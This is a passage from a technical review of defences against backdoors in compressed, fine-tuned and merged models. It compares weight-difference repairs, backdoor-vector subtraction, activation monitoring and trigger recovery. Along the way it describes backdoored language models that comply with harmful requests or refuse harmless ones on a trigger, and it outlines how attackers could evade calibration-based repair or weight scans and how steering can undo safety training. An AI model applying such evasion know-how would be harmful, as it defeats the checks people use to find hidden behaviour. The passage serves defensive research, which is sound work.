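| Generated text | 0% | 0% | 2.37% | 12.67% |
| Supplied answer | 0.07% | 0.67% | 1.71% | 6.67% |
| Prompt only | 0.07% | 0.67% | 0.30% | 2.00% |

The quantized model's inputs worked better in every case, although the full-precision model's inputs also removed most of the attack. The gap is widest for generated text, where the two models can generate different sentences and so reach different internal states, and narrowest for prompts, where both receive the same words.

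In two of the three settings, the planted behaviour itself may help the defender. A model that inserts a company's name into everyday answers will do so on many of the harmless prompts used for calibration, so the recorded inputs probably capture the behaviour without the defender having to recognise it. This doesn't explain the result for harmful compliance, since ordinary prompts give the model nothing harmful to comply with, but one direction derived from harmless prompts still reduced the ASR on Gemma-2-2B from 88.89% to zero. In this attack, at least, the rounding errors that disable refusal also affect ordinary text enough to be detected.

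The subject of the prompts made little difference in the three main settings, where general instructions, everyday conversations, mathematics problems and programming tasks all gave an ASR of 0%, both at rank 32 and with full-span repair. It mattered more in two harder settings. Against Q-Misalign's harmful-compliance attack on Gemma-2-2B, rank-32 repair left an ASR of 4.67% with conversations and 10.89% with programming tasks, while full-span repair stayed between 1.33% and 1.70%. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance whether the subject of the prompts will matter.

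Full-span repair has also failed on prompts of the kind used to build it. In an 8-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B that ACL had trained to refuse harmless requests, it lowered the refusal rate only from 54.67% to 30.67%. The full-precision model refused none of these requests. Some of the weight difference behind these refusals therefore seems to lie outside the directions found with the 50 prompts.

### The same correction as accuracy repair

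Engineers were adding small high-precision matrices to quantized models before anyone used them against backdoors. Zhang and colleagues worked out which such matrix best keeps a layer's output accurate. It is the correction C of rank r that minimises the average squared length of (e − C)a over the calibration inputs a. Let R be the average of aaᵀ, which measures how strong the inputs are and how they vary together. Computing C takes three steps.

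1. The average error equals the squared size of (e − C)R^½, the sum of the squares of its entries, where R^½ is the matrix square root of R.
2. The closest matrix of rank r to eR^½ keeps its r leading singular directions, so CR^½ = BBᵀeR^½. These are also the leading directions of the output discrepancies.
3. If R^½ has an inverse, it cancels from both sides, which leaves C = BBᵀe.

This is the same correction that ReQOR adds. Seo and colleagues prove the equivalence and extend it to a third method, EoRA. Liu, Khadkevich and colleagues (2024, *EoRA*) designed that method to recover accuracy lost to compression. The equivalence holds only if the layers have no bias terms, the methods use the same calibration inputs and rank, R is invertible, and EoRA makes no further approximations.

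In ReQOR's experiments, R is not invertible, because the calibration inputs cover on average only 29.2% of the input dimensions. QERA handles this by adding a small number to the diagonal of R^½ to make it invertible, while EoRA applies its correction only to the part of an input that resembles the calibration data. ReQOR uses the calibration prompts only to choose the output directions, then applies the true rounding error along those directions to any input. If a harmful request activates input dimensions that the harmless calibration prompts never used, ReQOR still corrects the rounding error from those dimensions along the chosen output directions.

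Seo and colleagues compared the methods on the 8-bit Gemma-2-2B with planted harmful compliance, using one direction per layer and 150 test prompts. QERA-approx is a version of QERA that takes less computation and ignores how inputs vary together.

| Method | Full-precision inputs, supplied answer | Quantized inputs, supplied answer | Quantized inputs, generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQOR | 6.67% | 0.67% | 0% |
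| QERA-exact | 6.67% | 1.33% | 0% |
| EoRA | 20.00% | 13.33% | 8.00% |
| QERA-approx | 44.67% | 43.33% | 42.67% |

The difference between 0.67% and 1.33% is one response out of 150 prompts, so QERA-exact was as good a defence as ReQOR here. EoRA's weaker result is consistent with its restriction to familiar inputs, but the way it compensates for earlier layers may also have contributed.

QERA-approx was a much worse defence than its accuracy would suggest. In Zhang and colleagues' 4-bit tests at rank 32, its average accuracy was within half a point of QERA-exact's on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.4 points lower on Gemma-2-2B. They found that most layers nearly satisfy its assumption that inputs are unrelated, but some attention layers clearly don't. The attacked model's behaviour may depend on such layers. The accuracy and defence tests used different ranks, so they can't confirm this,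 but they do show that a repair can preserve accuracy well and still be a poor defence.

The equivalence matters for whether ReQOR isolates the harmful component, because QERA and EoRA do not distinguish harmful errors from other errors. People use them to improve a compressed model's scores. In *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (2026), adding EoRA to compressed models raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.41 points. ReQOR likewise repairs the largest output errors, whatever their cause. When Seo and colleagues applied its full-span version to four clean quantized models, the models' average MMLU score rose from 59.25% to 60.70%.

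The attacks fail because they depend on large quantization errors, which an accuracy repair also removes. ReQOR is therefore practical for a defender who knows nothing about the attack, but the directions it restores contain ordinary errors as well as whatever the backdoor uses. Two further experiments could narrow down the harmful part. Restoring every direction except the leading one would show whether the attack needs the error in that direction. Adding only that error to the full-precision model would show whether it is enough to produce the behaviour.

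### Memory, and attacks that harmless prompts would miss

Across four models and three formats, the average model size was 9.74 GiB at 32 bits per weight and 2.81 GiB after quantization. ReQOR at rank 32 increased the quantized size by about 3%, to 2.90 GiB, while full-span repair increased it to 4.90 GiB. Storing the original weights at 16 bits would take about 4.87 GiB, so a defender who can use 16-bit weights saves no memory by choosing full-span repair.

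Using fewer prompts makes the full-span correction smaller. On Qwen2.5-3B with Egashira and colleagues' attack, the correction from 10 prompts was about 570 MiB and left an average ASR of 0.81%. With 100 prompts, it was 4,950 MiB and the ASR was 0.59%. The extra directions therefore did little against this attack, although they might matter against another one.

All the attacks in these experiments predate the defence, and none tries to keep its effect small on harmless inputs. Seo and colleagues list such attacks as untested. The two-output layer shows how one could work. Suppose the second input is 0 for every harmless prompt and 10 for the kind of request the attacker targets. The calibration data then contains no discrepancy in the second output, so even full-span repair does not change that output. On the targeted requests, the rounding error still shifts it by 0.04 × 10 = 0.4.

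A backdoor that also needs a trigger, as in the image attacks, would fit this description, but none of the language-model attacks tested against ReQOR uses one. It is unclear how easily an attacker could confine the effect to unusual inputs, since harmful and harmless text share much of a model's computation. More varied prompts would make such an attack harder to hide, but each direction added to a full-span repair takes more memory. A low-rank repair is smaller because it discards weak directions, which are the ones this attacker would use.

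## Can a backdoor learned in fine-tuning be subtracted?

The compression difference does not isolate an ordinary backdoor, so the defender needs another way to get a useful difference. If the base model is available, the defender can compare the suspect model with it, but that difference mixes the backdoor with everything else that fine-tuning changed. Researchers have tried to isolate the backdoor by training the suspect model a little further or by planting backdoors of their own. An older approach keeps the whole difference but compresses it so coarsely that the backdoor may stop working.

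### Strengthening the backdoor to find its direction

In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues estimate the harmful component by training the model towards the backdoor. The basic form of their method, TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor Arithmetic), requires a defender who knows the trigger and can add it to images.

1. Collect a small "forget set" of images that carry the trigger, each paired with the attacker's target label.
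2. Fine-tune the suspect model, with weights θₛ, on this set. Call the new weights θₜ.
3. Calculate the trigger vector τ = θₜ − θₛ.
4. Try several values of α on a validation set and deploy θₛ − ατ for the best one.

A linear model with two weights shows why the images in the forget set should vary. The first input represents an image's ordinary content and the second represents the trigger, so a triggered image might be (1, 1). Training the model to give a higher output on this image raises both weights equally, and subtracting that change would weaken ordinary recognition as much as the backdoor. If the set also includes a triggered image with the opposite content, (−1, 1), and both images change the weights by the same amount, their effects on the first weight cancel and their effects on the second add up. The total change τ then points along (0, 1), so subtracting it affects only the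 response to the trigger. The ordinary content of real images will not cancel exactly, but the trigger is the only thing all the images in the set share.

Abdelraheem and colleagues tested TBAR on CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuning its image encoder on three datasets with a trigger in 3% of the training images. They used 2,000 triggered images as the forget set. The BadNet trigger is a small patch of random noise, and WaNet slightly warps the whole image. In the table, each pair of figures gives clean accuracy and ASR, averaged over four runs. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how much of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning remained after the subtraction.

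| Dataset and trigger | CLIP before fine-tuning, accuracy | Backdoored | After TBAR | Fine-tuning gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, BadNet | 61.46% | 74.43% / 91.40% | 70.68% / 1.25% | 71% |
| SUN397, WaNet | 61.46% | 74.71% / 99.62% | 73.31% / 0.00% | 89% |
| CIFAR100, BadNet | 62.46% | 88.77% / 99.96% | 85.61% / 0.02% | 88% |
| CIFAR100, WaNet | 62.46% | 88.66% / 99.72% | 87.61% / 0.04% | 96% |
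| ImageNet-1K, BadNet | 59.58% | 67.23% / 93.56% | 63.85% / 1.96% | 56% |
| ImageNet-1K, WaNet | 59.58% | 67.64% / 99.86% | 65.77% / 0.00% | 77% |

TBAR almost completely removes the backdoor in every case. The researchers report that it keeps 96% of clean accuracy on average, but that figure includes the accuracy CLIP had before fine-tuning. A defender who has the original CLIP could deploy that instead, so a fairer measure is how much of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning survives. TBAR keeps little more than half of that gain on ImageNet-1K with the BadNet trigger.

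Some of this loss may be unrelated to the backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied common backdoor defences to a poisoned image classifier and to a twin trained in the same way on data with at most ten poisoned images. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by 2.10 points and the twin's by only 0.13. A defence called I-BAU lowered the twin's accuracy by 5.70 points, more than it lowered the poisoned model's, so the loss it causes can't be attributed to removing a backdoor. Subtracting TBAR's vector from a clean twin would show whether the loss it causes depends on the backdoor.

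Abdelraheem and colleagues attribute their success to weight disentanglement between clean and triggered images. As part of testing this, they checked whether adding the trigger vector to the original CLIP makes it respond to triggered images as the backdoored model does. The disentanglement error was low over a wide range of coefficients, which suggests that the vector can create the backdoor as well as remove it.

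Subtracting a vector calculated from a backdoored ImageNet-1K model also weakened the backdoor in models fine-tuned on CIFAR100 and SUN397 with the same trigger. The ASR fell to 0.53% or less on CIFAR100, where the attack had the same target label, and to between 0.99% and 5.08% on SUN397, where the label differed. With a trigger called Blended, which mixes noise into the whole image, accuracy on SUN397 also fell, from 74.81% to 62.91%. The original CLIP scores 61.46%, so the subtraction removed nearly all the accuracy gained in fine-tuning.

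Gradient ascent is a simpler method that uses the same triggered images without any subtraction. It changes the weights to make the model worse at giving the attacker's label. With one or two passes through the data, it could match TBAR, but further training often sharply reduced clean accuracy. TBAR's advantage is therefore mostly stability. It was much less sensitive to the length of training, and changing α by 10% in either direction made little difference in the WaNet tests.

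### Guessing the trigger

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot build the forget set. Abdelraheem and colleagues therefore combine TBAR with DECREE, an existing method that searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model represent different images in nearly the same way. They add the pattern it finds to clean images, check which label the model assigns, and use the images with that label as a substitute forget set.

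The defender can then measure the success rate of the substitute trigger, but not of the real one. The researchers noticed that the real trigger's success rate kept falling after the substitute's had reached zero, so they continued to raise α, typically for ten more steps, unless clean accuracy fell below 90% of its original value for ViT-B/32 or 98% for the larger ViT-L/14.

They tested both versions of TBAR on CLIP models they had trained on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet followed by attack success rate (ASR). The SIG attack adds a faint wave pattern to the image, and BadCLIP uses a patch optimised for attacking CLIP.

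| Model and trigger | Backdoored | TBAR, trigger known | TBAR, trigger estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadNet | 61.69% / 84.48% | 59.28% / 0.38% | 60.29% / 0.33% |
| ViT-B/32, Blended | 61.39% / 99.67% | 60.46% / 0.09% | 55.56% / 0.90% |
| ViT-B/32, WaNet | 61.32% / 93.12% | 60.14% / 0.05% | 56.85% / 0.64% |
| ViT-B/32, SIG | 61.36% / 99.01% | 59.02% / 0.42% | 55.41% / 5.43% |
| ViT-L/14, BadNet | 74.89% / 99.93% | 74.16% / 0.14% | 74.26% / 15.28% |
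| ViT-L/14, BadCLIP | 74.83% / 99.97% | 72.67% / 0.14% | Backdoor not detected |

When the trigger is known, TBAR compares well with fine-tuning on clean data. After CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes on 100,000 clean pairs, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 73.63% of the time on ViT-L/14. CleanCLIP also reduced accuracy more. On the smaller model with the Blended trigger, CIFAR100 accuracy fell from 64.65% to 52.31% after CleanCLIP, but was 64.94% after TBAR.

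Results vary more when the trigger is estimated. For Blended and SIG, the repaired accuracy is just above the 90% limit of about 55.2%, so the loss in accuracy seems to depend on how much the defender was willing to accept. On the larger model, using the estimated BadNet trigger left an attack success rate of 15.28%. The approach fails completely against BadCLIP because DECREE does not detect it.

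This version also relies on a clean model more than its description suggests. DECREE flags a backdoor when the recovered pattern is much smaller than the one it finds in a clean encoder of the same architecture. On ViT-B/32, the pattern covered 14.74% of the input range for clean CLIP, 2.12% for BadNet and 9.23% for WaNet. The WaNet pattern was only about a third smaller than the clean one, although the paper describes the patterns from backdoored models as ten times smaller. In the SIG test, the recovered pattern led both the backdoored model and the clean one to output "television". The researchers identified the real target, "banana", only by comparing the two models' scores for every label. The clean model in these experiments was the original CLIP, which had higher ImageNet accuracy (63.34% for ViT-B/32) than any of the repaired versions.

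### Backdoor vectors and merged models

A clean twin removes the need to estimate the trigger's direction. Pawlak and colleagues use such twins to calculate backdoor vectors and study how merging models affects them. Merging adds scaled-down task vectors from several contributors to their shared base model. In the main test, one of ten contributors is an attacker and every task vector is multiplied by 0.1, so the merged model contains a tenth of the backdoor vector.

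This dilution is enough to disable an ordinary patch trigger. On the image datasets CIFAR100 and ImageNet100, the attack success rate after merging was only 0.2% and 0.26%, respectively. *Lethe* (2025) uses dilution to defend language models. It trains a benign model on a small set of clean data and merges it with the backdoored one, so there is no need to find the backdoor's direction.

BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging, still had an attack success rate of 27.29% on CIFAR100 and 84.01% on ImageNet100. The attacker optimises the patch to exploit a weakness that the base model already has. Pawlak and colleagues call this an inherent trigger and show that it can also affect the base model and merged models to which no attacker has contributed. The weight difference therefore contains only part of the cause, and even the clean twin that an exact subtraction restores could be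 vulnerable to the patch.

Backdoor vectors from different attacks can also strengthen one another. Adding a second BadMerging vector raised the attack success rate of the first. The increase was large when the attacks differed only in random seed or patch position, and smaller when they had different target labels or training tasks. A vector from BadNets, the ordinary patch attack, also strengthened BadMerging, but not vice versa.

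The vectors' directions show a similar pattern. The average cosine similarity between BadMerging vectors was 0.60 to 0.72, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 for ordinary task vectors. Such figures need careful interpretation because the subtraction can itself create similarity. Suppose two backdoored models and one clean twin differ from a common average by independent random changes of equal size. If we subtract the same twin from both models, its random changes appear in both differences, and the expected cosine is 0.5 even though the backdoors have nothing in common. Subtracting a separate twin from each model avoids this.

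An attacker can use backdoor vectors too. Pawlak and colleagues subtracted each of five clean models from the same backdoored model, added up the differences, and kept only the weights whose sign agreed in all five. This "sparse backdoor vector" raised BadMerging's attack success rate after merging to 97.21% on CIFAR100 and 99.99% on ImageNet100. Keeping the same number of weights at random gave 35.93% and 92.55%, so sign agreement helped identify the weights that matter to the attack.

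Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS) is a defence that relies on the similarity between backdoor attacks. The defender plants a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, in one copy of the base model and trains a second copy on the same data without the backdoor. When merging the contributors' models, the defender subtracts a multiple of the difference between the two copies' weights. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target or data.

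Subtracting the white-square vector at a strength of 0.3 lowered BadMerging's attack success rate (ASR) from 27.29% to 20.65% on CIFAR100 and from 84.01% to 66.83% on ImageNet100, while accuracy fell by less than half a point. At a strength of 0.5, the ASR fell to 11.10% on CIFAR100 and 50.74% on ImageNet100, and accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. IBVS was weaker against sparse backdoor vectors. When the attacker combined three vectors, a strength of 0.5 reduced the ASR from 79.68% to 47.09% on CIFAR100, but only from 99.71% to 96.42% on ImageNet100.

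Pawlak and colleagues describe IBVS in their abstract as effective even against an entirely unknown threat, but elsewhere they call it a simple baseline. The second description fits the results better, because the attack still succeeds half the time after IBVS is applied. TBAR did far better against BadMerging in a different merging test, lowering the attack success rate from 99.92% to 0.05%, but the defender had the actual trigger. The gap between the two results suggests that the attacks share some structure, though too little for one backdoor's vector to cancel another's.

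### Planting new backdoors in the suspect model

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) also plant their own backdoors, but they start from the suspect model and do not subtract the result. They target instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The defender does not know the trigger or the planted behaviour and has no clean version of the model.

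Li and Kim began by finding out which parts of the weight difference a backdoor depends on. Each block of a language model contains an attention module, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes each word's representation separately. They took a poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat and undid the changes that poisoning had made to either the attention modules or the MLPs.

| Changes undone | Effect on the backdoor |
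|---|---|
| All attention modules | Still works |
| All MLPs | Stops working |
| MLPs in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks | Still works |
| MLPs in 12 or more consecutive blocks | Stops working |
| Both kinds of module in 4 to 6 blocks | Stops working |

The backdoor also survived when Li and Kim shuffled the MLP changes between blocks. They conclude that the MLPs store the link between trigger and behaviour redundantly, and that attention amplifies the trigger's signal. They also say that any single block can activate the backdoor. That is hard to reconcile with their table, where undoing the changes in 12 of Llama-2-7B's 32 blocks stopped the backdoor from working, even though 20 poisoned MLPs remained. The results fit a simpler explanation, in which each block contributes a little and the backdoor needs enough of them. In either case, a defender can't expect to remove such a backdoor by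 correcting one or two layers.

These experiments required the weights from before the poisoning. To do without them, Li and Kim create several pairs of models from the suspect one. For each pair, they invent a trigger and a harmful response. In one example, the word "PurpleWolf" makes the model insult the user. One member of the pair trains on clean examples mixed with examples of this backdoor, and the other trains on the clean examples alone. The difference between them is

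Δ = θ_poisoned − θ_clean.

Both members start from the suspect model, so its weights cancel. Write the suspect model as θ₀ + B, where B is the original backdoor's contribution. If clean training adds c and the invented backdoor adds p, then

Δ = (θ₀ + B + c + p) − (θ₀ + B + c) = p.

The difference Δ therefore contains the invented backdoor and nothing of the original one, at least when the contributions add up. Subtracting Δ from the suspect model, which doesn't have the invented backdoor, would leave the original one in place.

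Li and Kim instead use the differences to find which components to edit. They score each attention head and each MLP channel by how consistently it changes across the pairs, and take the highest-scoring share in each layer as the "backdoor signature". They then remove or reset those components in the suspect model and fine-tune it lightly to restore its fluency. The method transfers only the location of the changes, so it depends on the real backdoor using the same components as the invented ones.

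They report that this consistently eliminated backdoors that made models steer the sentiment of their answers, refuse particular requests or insert malicious code, while the models kept their ability to generate text. The triggers included single words, combinations of words and whole instructions. The method worked both when the defender had access to all the weights and when the defender could change only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added matrices that holds the fine-tuning. But these results alone do not show that the signature identified the right components, because the fine-tuning that follows could also weaken a backdoor. Resetting an equal number of randomly chosen components before the same fine-tuning would separate the two effects.

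Other work supports the assumption that backdoors share mechanisms. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that when a defender injects known backdoors into a compromised language model, the existing backdoor and the new ones move close together in the model's internal representations. Its method, Locphylax, then fine-tunes the model to give harmless answers, which reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41%. These methods may differ from IBVS in needing only that backdoors share a location or representation, which is a weaker requirement than having one backdoor's weight changes cancel another's.

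*Plato's Form* (2026) describes ProtoPurify, an approach between the two. It builds a typical backdoor direction from pairs of clean and backdoored models, finds the layers of the suspect model that align with it, and suppresses only the aligned part of those layers' weights. A service that checks many models could prepare these pairs in advance. The paper also reports that purification preserves the performance of clean models, which matters to a defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor.

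### Compressing the fine-tuning difference

An earlier proposal needs no estimate of the backdoor's direction. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied BitDelta, a method for storing many fine-tuned versions of one base model in less space. BitDelta keeps the base at full precision and stores only the sign of each entry in the fine-tuning difference, which takes one bit. All the entries in a weight matrix share a single size, γ, which starts as the average absolute value of the original entries. BitDelta then adjusts γ until the outputs match those of the fine-tuned model as closely as possible on harmless data.

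For example, if four entries of the difference are 0.020, −0.001, 0.003 and −0.008, their average absolute value is 0.008. Compression gives every entry this size but keeps its sign, so the entries become 0.008, −0.008, 0.008 and −0.008. Changes larger than the average shrink, and smaller ones grow.

To test whether backdoors survive this, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on 100 harmful requests that contained a trigger and received harmful answers, along with 100 that received safe answers. In a second attack, the trigger made the model start its answer with "This answer has been watermarked." The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered prompts after the longest training they tried for each attack.

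| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, one-bit difference | Fixed sentence, before | Fixed sentence, one-bit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47% | 0% | 95% | 9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 65% | 1% | 62% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 64% | 83% | 34% |
| Qwen2-7B | 76% | 16% | 32% | 0% |

Compressing the whole fine-tuned model to 8 bits barely changed these rates, so the protection came from compressing the difference. The paper's headline reduction of 64.46% for harmful backdoors is the drop in the average harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B's answers, from 2.87 to 1.02 on a scale from 1 (completely harmless) to 5.

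Mistral-7B is the clear exception. Liu and colleagues suggest that its safety depends on a fixed system prompt that malicious fine-tuning easily overrides. The attacks were also crude. Before compression, Llama-2-7B inserted the fixed sentence in 54% of its answers even without the trigger, which any user would have noticed. A more carefully trained backdoor might be harder to remove.

The loss of utility varied by model. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the accuracy of the models with the harmful backdoor fell from 64.3% to 59.2% for Llama-2-7B and from 68.3% to 59.4% for Llama-2-13B, but by less than two points for Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B.

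BitDelta does not distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, so it may work partly by weakening all of the fine-tuning, with the backdoor failing before the useful skills do. If the entries of the difference follow a bell curve centred on zero, the one-bit version, with γ at its starting value, equals the original difference scaled to 2/π (about 64%) of its strength, plus an error at right angles to it. Scaling the uncompressed difference to 64% would test this explanation. If that removed the backdoor equally well, the one-bit format would have no special protective effect.

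### What the defender must already have

These methods ask for very different things.

| Method | Trigger | Clean twin | Base model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBAR | Yes | No | No | Triggered images with the target label |
| TBAR with an estimated trigger | No | No | A clean encoder, for detection | Clean images |
| Subtracting the exact backdoor vector | No | Yes | No | None |
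| IBVS | No | No | Yes | Data to train a backdoored model and its twin |
| Li and Kim's purification | No | No | No | Clean data and training for several pairs of models |
| One-bit difference | No | No | Yes | Calibration data |

TBAR has the strongest published results, but it assumes the defender knows the trigger, which is the most useful thing to know. A defender might know it after an incident in which someone discovered it, but not when checking a newly downloaded model. A defender who has a clean twin of the model doesn't need to repair the backdoored one. The base model is easier to get, since many publishers name the model they started from. With it, the defender can use IBVS or one-bit compression, but neither reliably removes a backdoor.

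Li and Kim's method needs none of the three, but the defender still has to decide how many components to remove. The strength of IBVS is also hard to choose, as α was for QVec, because the defender can measure the loss of accuracy but not the fall in ASR. TBAR's user can measure the effect on a substitute trigger, but the 15.28% that remained on ViT-L/14 shows how far the substitute can be from the real one. BitDelta sets γ automatically by matching the outputs of the fine-tuned model. That model is the backdoored one, so if the calibration data contained the trigger, the adjustment would favour keeping the backdoor.

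## Can a weight difference show what the hidden behaviour is?

The repairs described so far change a model before the defender knows what the attacker taught it. A defender who could read the behaviour or its trigger from the weight difference would know what to cancel and could test whether the repair had worked. Three papers describe attempts to do this for fine-tuned language models by comparing them with their base models. All three methods look for a few patterns that stand out in the weight difference.

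### Splitting the difference into directions

Zhong and Raghunathan call their method WeightWatch. It applies singular value decomposition, the technique behind ReQOR, to the difference between a fine-tuned matrix and the same matrix in the base model:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, the vector v is a pattern in the layer's input, u is the pattern that the matrix adds to its output when the input matches v, and σ sets the strength. If σ is 3 and v · a is 0.5 for some input a, the term adds 1.5 times u to the output. The terms come in order of strength.

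A simplified case shows why fine-tuning might leave only a few strong terms. When a model trains on a single example, each step changes the matrix by a multiple of gvᵀ, where v is the matrix's input and g depends on the error. If v stays the same, the changes from any number of steps share the factor vᵀ and add up to a single term. Real training uses many examples with different inputs, but poisoned examples that share a trigger should change the matrix in similar ways and produce a strong term of their own.

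A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each attention module and each MLP reads from it and adds its result back. WeightWatch analyses the last matrix in each module because its output goes directly into the residual stream. It keeps the 20 leading output directions u from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

### Monitoring a model in use

WeightWatch does not translate the directions into words. It monitors how strongly the model's activations align with them.

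1. Run ordinary conversations through the model. For each direction, record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with any token's activations.
2. Compute the same similarities for each new input.
3. Flag the input if any similarity falls outside its recorded range.
4. Widen the range to include the new value.

The false-positive rate has a simple bound. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For Llama-2-7B, WeightWatch monitors 1,160 directions across 29 of the 32 layers. With 45,000 calibration conversations and one range per direction, the bound is about 5%. The measured false-positive rates were below 1%, probably because an unusual conversation tends to fall outside several ranges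 at once and because the method ignores very small overshoots.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They calibrated on a mixture of two public chat collections, WildChat and UltraChat. Some of the models were trained with LoRA adapters, some by fine-tuning all the weights, and some by reinforcement learning with poisoned human feedback.

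| Training and trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, one rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA, several words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA, any one of several words | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA, "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA, "Discussing OpenAI" | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights, any one of two words | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% |
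| Reinforcement learning, one string | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise their detection rate as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the third row. They attribute that row's result to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in the calibration conversations. When they retrained the model with rarer words, the share flagged before the answer rose to 52.53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 69.70%. Common trigger words can therefore explain only part of the weakness.

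The figures also cover only the first time someone uses the trigger. The monitor then widens its range, so a later prompt with the same trigger could go unnoticed unless the operator keeps flagged inputs out of the record.

### Steering along the directions

The same directions can be used to change the model's behaviour. When an activation a looks abnormal along a direction u of length 1, WeightWatch can replace it with

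a − (a · u)u,

which removes the part of the activation that lies along u. The weights stay the same, so a defender can limit the change to flagged inputs.

The steering tests used models trained to forget or suppress material, so removing the effect of fine-tuning should bring the material back. One was a version of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Unlearning had lowered its score on a biology test from 63.7 to 31.2, and steering raised it to 56.2, recovering 77% of the loss. For this result, Zhong and Raghunathan had to loosen the criterion for flagging inputs, which raised the false-positive rate to 8.54%. With a stricter criterion that had a false-positive rate of 0.94%, steering raised the score only to 39.7.

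Steering also worked on a Llama-3-8B model trained to block harmful answers. Starting the answer with a compliant sentence did not break the model's defences, but when steering was added, 82.08% of attacks succeeded. Steering did not fully restore the knowledge of a third model, which had been trained to forget Harry Potter. After steering, it placed the spider Aragog in the Harry Potter series but named R. L. Stine as the author. The leading directions can therefore control some fine-tuned behaviours but not all, and an attacker can use the same technique to undo safety training.

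### Finding out what a direction represents

To interpret a direction, Zhong and Raghunathan collect the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity to it and ask GPT-5.1 to summarise what they have in common. They did this with a million conversations for three widely used chat models. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test on 50 prompts, Qwen used emoji in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

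This procedure can describe only behaviours that appear in the calibration data, as the paper acknowledges. If no calibration conversation contains the trigger, the trigger will not appear in any summary. Monitoring, however, works best when the trigger is absent from the calibration data, because it then looks abnormal when it is used later. A defender with a newly downloaded model may therefore be able to detect the first use of an unknown trigger but is unlikely to learn about it beforehand.

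The leading directions also do not reflect everything in the training data. Political material made up between 1.74% and 3.74% of the samples that Zhong and Raghunathan examined from OLMo's fine-tuning data, but no summary of an OLMo direction mentioned it. They suggest that some of the data may not have changed the model's behaviour. Finding no suspicious direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

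### Recovering the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The test models answer questions about capital cities and should ignore the wrong answers that users sometimes suggest. When the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", one backdoored model agrees with the user's suggestion instead.

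The idea is that fine-tuning a model to respond to a certain word must change how early layers process that word. Khilar therefore uses the matrices that read from the residual stream, which are the query, key and value matrices in attention and the input matrices of the MLP. The method has four steps.

1. Run the trusted base model on each token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year". Record the average input x that each layer receives for that token.
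2. Multiply x by the difference between the suspect's matrix and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model. The length of the result, ‖ΔW x‖, measures how differently the two matrices respond to the token. Average it over the matrices in the module.
3. Compare this value with the values for pairs of clean fine-tuned models, and express it in standard deviations above their average.
4. Take each token's highest score over the scanned layers, and report the top token that is alphabetic and at least three letters long.

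The base model runs only in the first step, and the defender can reuse the results for every suspect built on it.

The comparison in the third step is essential because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The uncorrected scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose a common token scores 5.0 in the suspect, and clean pairs average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the token is only half a standard deviation above normal. If "ledger" scores 2.0 and clean pairs average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is ten standard deviations above normal, although its uncorrected score is lower. In a direct test on three backdoors, Khilar recovered all three triggers with this correction and none without it.

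Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the triggers for the final tests and counted a success only if the top token belonged to the trigger phrase. The table gives the number of backdoored models for which the procedure succeeded.

| Attack | SmolLM2-360M | GPT-2-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Layers 0–5 left unchanged | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Layers 0–5 left unchanged, then trained on clean data | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
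| Layers 0–12 left unchanged | 4 of 8 | Not tested |
| Layers 0–12 left unchanged, then filled with harmless-looking changes | 0 of 16 | Not tested |

The method normally scans layers 0 to 8, which explains the last row. The attacker trained the backdoor into later layers and put innocuous weight changes in the earlier ones. All eight models kept a fully working backdoor when these changes were random noise of the right size, but four of the eight lost it when the changes came from a real clean fine-tune.

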